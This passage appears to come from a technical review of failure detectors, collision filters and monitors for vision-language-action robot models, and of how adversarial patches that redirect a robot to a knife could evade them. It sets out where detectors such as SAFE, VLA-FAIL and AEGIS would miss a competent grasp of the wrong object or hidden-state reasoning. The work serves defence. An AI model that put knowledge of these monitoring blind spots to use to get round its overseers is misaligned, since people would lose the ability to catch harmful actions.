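To train the detector, the SAFE team ran VLA models on a range of tasks and labelled each run as a success or a failure. A small network g then learned to turn each vector e into a number. In the simpler of two versions, the failure score at step t is

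s_t = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(e_t))

Here σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, so the score rises quickly when many steps look bad. Training raises the score throughout failed runs and lowers it throughout successful ones.

The alarm threshold changes over the course of a run. The team set it from the scores of successful runs, using conformal calibration, as CertVLA does. If the user sets a limit α of 5%, no more than 5% of new successful runs should ever cross the threshold. This limit applies to the whole run, so false alarms don't add up from pass to pass, but it may not hold for a new kind of task.

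The AUC for telling failed runs from successful ones was as follows:

| Robot model and test suite | Tasks used in training | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.727 | 0.735 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 0.901 | 0.804 |
| π0, LIBERO | 0.735 | 0.733 |
| π0 (a reproduction), SimplerEnv | 0.895 | 0.848 |
| Average | 0.814 | 0.780 |

On new tasks, SAFE's average was about 0.04 higher than the best rival method's. Still, a failed run would score lower than a successful one about 22% of the time. Measures of a model's uncertainty about its own action tokens did much worse, averaging between 0.54 and 0.62, so a robot's confidence is a weak indicator of whether it is succeeding. SAFE adds less than a millisecond per pass.

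A robot often does well until something goes wrong, so labelling every step of a failed run as bad is crude. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) compare only the most suspicious step of a failed run with the most suspicious step of a successful one, and train their model to score the first higher. They report balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of failed and successful runs judged correctly) up to 11.7 points higher than that of the strongest competing method of the same type.

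### Detectors that need no failures

Collecting failed runs is expensive and can be dangerous. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, use two signals that don't require any.

The first measures how far the model's last-layer vector f is from those it produces on its training data:

D = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

μ is the average training vector, and Σ describes how much the vectors normally vary in each direction. A shift in a direction where the vectors vary little therefore counts for more than an equal shift where they vary a lot. For models that start from random noise, Seligmann and colleagues calculate f from the same noise every time, so that only the robot's inputs can change f.

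The second signal measures how much a robot's successive plans disagree. A robot usually carries out only the first part of each chunk of movements before planning again, so the unused part of the old plan overlaps with the new one. If the robot repeatedly switches between, say, planning to move left and planning to move right, something is probably wrong. The score divides the disagreement by how far the gripper is moving, because a one-centimetre change matters more in slow, precise work.

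The detector raises an alarm if either signal crosses its threshold. On LIBERO-Plus, a version of LIBERO with added disturbances, it scored 0.94 for the X-VLA model and 0.72 for π0.5, where 1 means catching every failure with no false alarms. The movement signal alone did slightly better, at 0.96 and 0.75, but the internal signal tends to catch failures earlier. Using both signals slowed the robots by about 1% to 2%.

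### A competent grasp of the wrong object

Nobody appears to have tested any of these detectors on reasoning attacks, but they would probably miss many of the attacks that work best.

SAFE's examples of failure are missed grasps, poor insertions, unstable movements, slips and freezing. A hijacked robot that grasps a knife cleanly shows none of these failures, and its internal vectors may look much like those from a successful run of "pick up the knife". Huang and colleagues' plot of InstructVLA's vectors also suggests this.

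The user's instruction also affects the vectors, so a conflict between "carrot" and the knife could leave a trace that a detector might learn to recognize. This seems less likely for GraspVLA, which ignored the instruction when it conflicted with the chain. Seligmann and colleagues warn that their detector can miss failures that are consistent in both vectors and movements, such as when a robot ignores its instruction.

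Attacks that only partly work should be easier to detect. In about half of the physical trials with the uncovered TRAP patch, GraspVLA's reasoning changed but the robot didn't deliver the knife. If the arm wavered between objects in some of those trials, its successive plans would have conflicted, which might have set off an alarm. Counting alarms in trials where the attack failed anyway could make the detectors look more useful than they are.

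A defender could try adding runs where the robot competently handles the wrong object to SAFE's training data, labelled as failures. These runs would at least give the detector examples of the right kind of mistake, and the swap experiment on GraspVLA already produces them without a patch.

Another option is a vision-language model that compares the instruction with pictures of what the robot did. *I-FailSense* (2025) argues that detecting wrong-object errors requires this comparison, whereas a missed grasp is visible without knowing the task. *Guardian* (2025) reports that a detector of this type caught 85% of the runs in which a robot handled the wrong object, but only 63% of the plans that included the wrong object. These were ordinary errors, with no adversarial patch in view.

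The main drawback of vision-language monitors is that they are slow. Park and colleagues found their detector more than 2,000 times faster than one, and they note that such monitors tend to detect a failure only once it has fully happened, when the robot may already be holding the knife. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) combines the two types in a monitor called Sentinel, which uses a statistical test to detect erratic movements and a vision-language model to detect steady movements that don't accomplish the task. This division is well suited to detecting reasoning attacks, because a successful one produces steady movements towards the wrong goal.

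A detector can also look for the patch instead of the failure. *Detect and Suppress* describes a linear probe, a weighted sum of the numbers in one of π0.5's internal vectors, trained to tell whether a patch is in view. It caught 82% to 85% of the patch's appearances, with a false alarm rate below 1%. Such a probe could in principle work even if the robot moves normally. However, the researchers made only one patch for each robot model, a kind that pushes movements to extremes. They leave testing on unseen attacks to future work, so the probe may have learned to recognise that patch and little else.

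### Limits on movement

A safety filter sits between the model and the motors and changes any movement that would break a stated limit. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, built one called AEGIS to prevent collisions. It works as follows:

1. A vision-language model receives the instruction and a picture, and names the one object most likely to get in the way.
2. An object detector finds that object, and depth cameras measure its position and shape.
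3. The system draws an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) around the object and another around the gripper.
4. At every step, it chooses the movement u closest to the one the VLA model proposed that keeps the two ellipsoids apart.

In symbols, the last step is

minimise ‖u − u_VLA‖², subject to dh/dt ≥ −10h

where h is the gap between the ellipsoids. When the gap is 5 centimetres, it can shrink by at most 50 centimetres a second. At 1 centimetre the limit is 10 centimetres a second, and at zero the gripper can't get any closer. If the proposed movement already obeys the limit, the robot carries it out unchanged.

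Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS on 1,600 simulated episodes with obstacles near the target or in the gripper's path. The share of episodes without a collision rose from 17.1% with π0.5 alone to 68.9% with AEGIS. Task success rose from 57.8% to 67.5%, because the robot less often knocked things over and blocked its own way. The filter's calculation takes 0.356 milliseconds per step. Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper can't hit the obstacle, but the proof assumes that the system has found the right object and measured it accurately. They attribute the remaining collisions mostly to errors in finding or measuring the object, and sometimes to parts of the arm that the filter doesn't cover.

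Suppose a patch sends the robot to the knife instead of the carrot, and a bottle is in the way. AEGIS would probably identify the bottle as the obstacle and guide the gripper around it to the knife. No movement would break the collision limit, and the attacker's task might succeed more often, since the arm wouldn't get stuck on the bottle. A filter can't solve this by forbidding all contact, because the robot has to touch whatever it picks up.

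If the vision-language model happened to name the knife as the obstacle, AEGIS would keep the gripper away from it and stop the attack. A rule could make this reliable by keeping the gripper away from any blade unless the user's instruction calls for one, and it wouldn't need to detect the attack. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) cites two earlier filters: AEGIS, which enforces geometric limits, and another system that enforces limits based on what objects mean. No one seems to have published a test of a rule about blades against a reasoning attack.

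The rule would still need an object detector that recognises the knife in a patched picture. It would also protect only against the dangers on its list, so an attacker could instead have the robot fetch the wrong medicine bottle. Strict limits can also prevent legitimate work. In an example from *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), a filter that kept a robot from spilling the contents of a bag also stopped it from lifting the bag.

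### Models that reason in hidden states

RD-VLA reasons by passing its internal vectors through the same small network 12 times before it outputs a movement. It never writes a sentence, box or path, so there is no chain for a person or program to check. Trinh and colleagues compared its task success with that of two other models:

| Model | Form of reasoning | Clean | Strong image noise | White-box image attack |
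|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | None | 96.5% | 89.0% | 18.2% |
| DeepThinkVLA | Text | 93.0% | 92.7% | 49.8% |
| RD-VLA | Hidden vectors | 89.2% | 14.8% | 0.0% |

The noise and the attack both changed the whole image, so these results don't cover patches. RD-VLA is also the smallest of the three models and the only one with hidden reasoning, so its results can't show that hidden reasoning is fragile in general.

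Shortening the robot's reasoning by making fewer trips through the network did not protect it from attack. Trinh and colleagues tried 4, 8 and 12 trips, and a given change to the picture altered the movements by almost exactly the same amount each time. This is evidence against the explanation that each trip magnifies the error from the one before. Success under attack was zero in all three cases, and with only 4 trips, success on clean pictures fell to 72.8%.

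A monitor that checked only for unusual movements flagged every RD-VLA run under the white-box attack, but it recovered none of them because it could only stop the robot. It probably caught every run because the attack disrupted the movements so badly. The same kind of monitor missed most attacked runs on DeepThinkVLA, and it might also miss an attack that steered RD-VLA smoothly towards a knife.

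Trinh and colleagues leave open whether probes of the internal vectors would do better. SAFE is a natural candidate because it needs no text, but nobody appears to have tested it on RD-VLA. A simpler monitor would use a separate camera and object detector to track which object the gripper is approaching. If the user said "carrot" and the gripper keeps getting closer to the knife, the monitor can raise an alarm even if the reasoning is unreadable.

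### After the alarm

Any response works better if the alarm comes early, because even a perfect response to a late alarm may leave the robot somewhere it can't recover from. When Wu, Guo and colleagues removed a patch partway through long tasks, waiting two seconds to remove it cut the robot's success rate by more than half.

**Stopping** is the simplest response, and its drawback is the easiest to measure. When Trinh and colleagues counted every flagged run as stopped, their combined reasoning-and-action monitor lowered success on clean pictures by about 8 percentage points on average, and by 10 or more on two of the four task sets. The robot would therefore complete fewer tasks even when no one was attacking it.

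**Asking the user** saves some of those tasks. SAFE suggests that a person could take over after an alarm, but doesn't measure the result. With α at 5%, a robot that completes 1,000 tasks would interrupt someone unnecessarily up to 50 times, which adds up to 25 minutes if each interruption takes 30 seconds. People who are asked every day may also start approving without looking.

The wording of the question to the user also matters. "Shall I pick up the knife?" would expose a TRAP attack immediately. But if a patch had changed the robot's movements and not its reasoning chain, a question based on the chain would mention the carrot, and the user would say yes. Showing the user which object the gripper is approaching would be safer, and it is the only option for RD-VLA.

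**Replanning from another camera** could let the robot finish the task without help. It delays the robot by one more pass of the model, about 1.3 seconds on InstructVLA. The new angle may stop the patch from working, but it may also make the robot's model fail. In the SEAL experiments, π0 did far worse when the background and camera angle changed. The second camera therefore has to be one the model was trained with, and a tablecloth will probably be visible from there too.

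**Correcting the model's internal state** is the one response here with results against a patch. After its probe detects a patch, *Detect and Suppress* weakens a feature, a direction in the model's internal vectors that becomes active when the patch is in view:

h′ = h − λ × z × d

Here h is the internal vector, d is the direction, z is how active the feature is, and λ sets the strength of the correction. The patch appeared intermittently, three or ten times per run. With ten appearances, the correction raised π0.5's success rate from 26.0% to 32.4%, compared with 54.4% on clean pictures. Applying the correction all the time on clean pictures cut success to 35.2%, so the detector is needed to limit when it is applied.

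On a second model, SmolVLA, the defence gained at most 1.4 points under attack and lost 4.8 points when there was no attack. At those rates, it would cause more failures than it prevented unless over three quarters of runs were under attack. The tests also didn't cover a patch that stays in view for most of the task, as a TRAP patch would.

**Handing over to a simpler controller** means switching to a program that doesn't use the VLA model. It could raise the arm and wait, or use an ordinary object detector and grasp planner to pick up the carrot. A patch made only for the VLA model wouldn't affect this program, but a simple program can't do most of the tasks people buy such a robot for. There seems to be no published test of a handover during a patch attack.

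Returning control to the VLA model afterwards could also cause problems. AEGIS gives some idea of their size, because it too moves the arm in ways the model didn't choose. Hu and colleagues found that avoiding an obstacle sometimes left the arm in a position that was rare in π0.5's training data, such as unusually high above the table, and the model then behaved erratically. On the long tasks, AEGIS raised the share of collision-free episodes from 16.5% to 59.8%, but task success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%.
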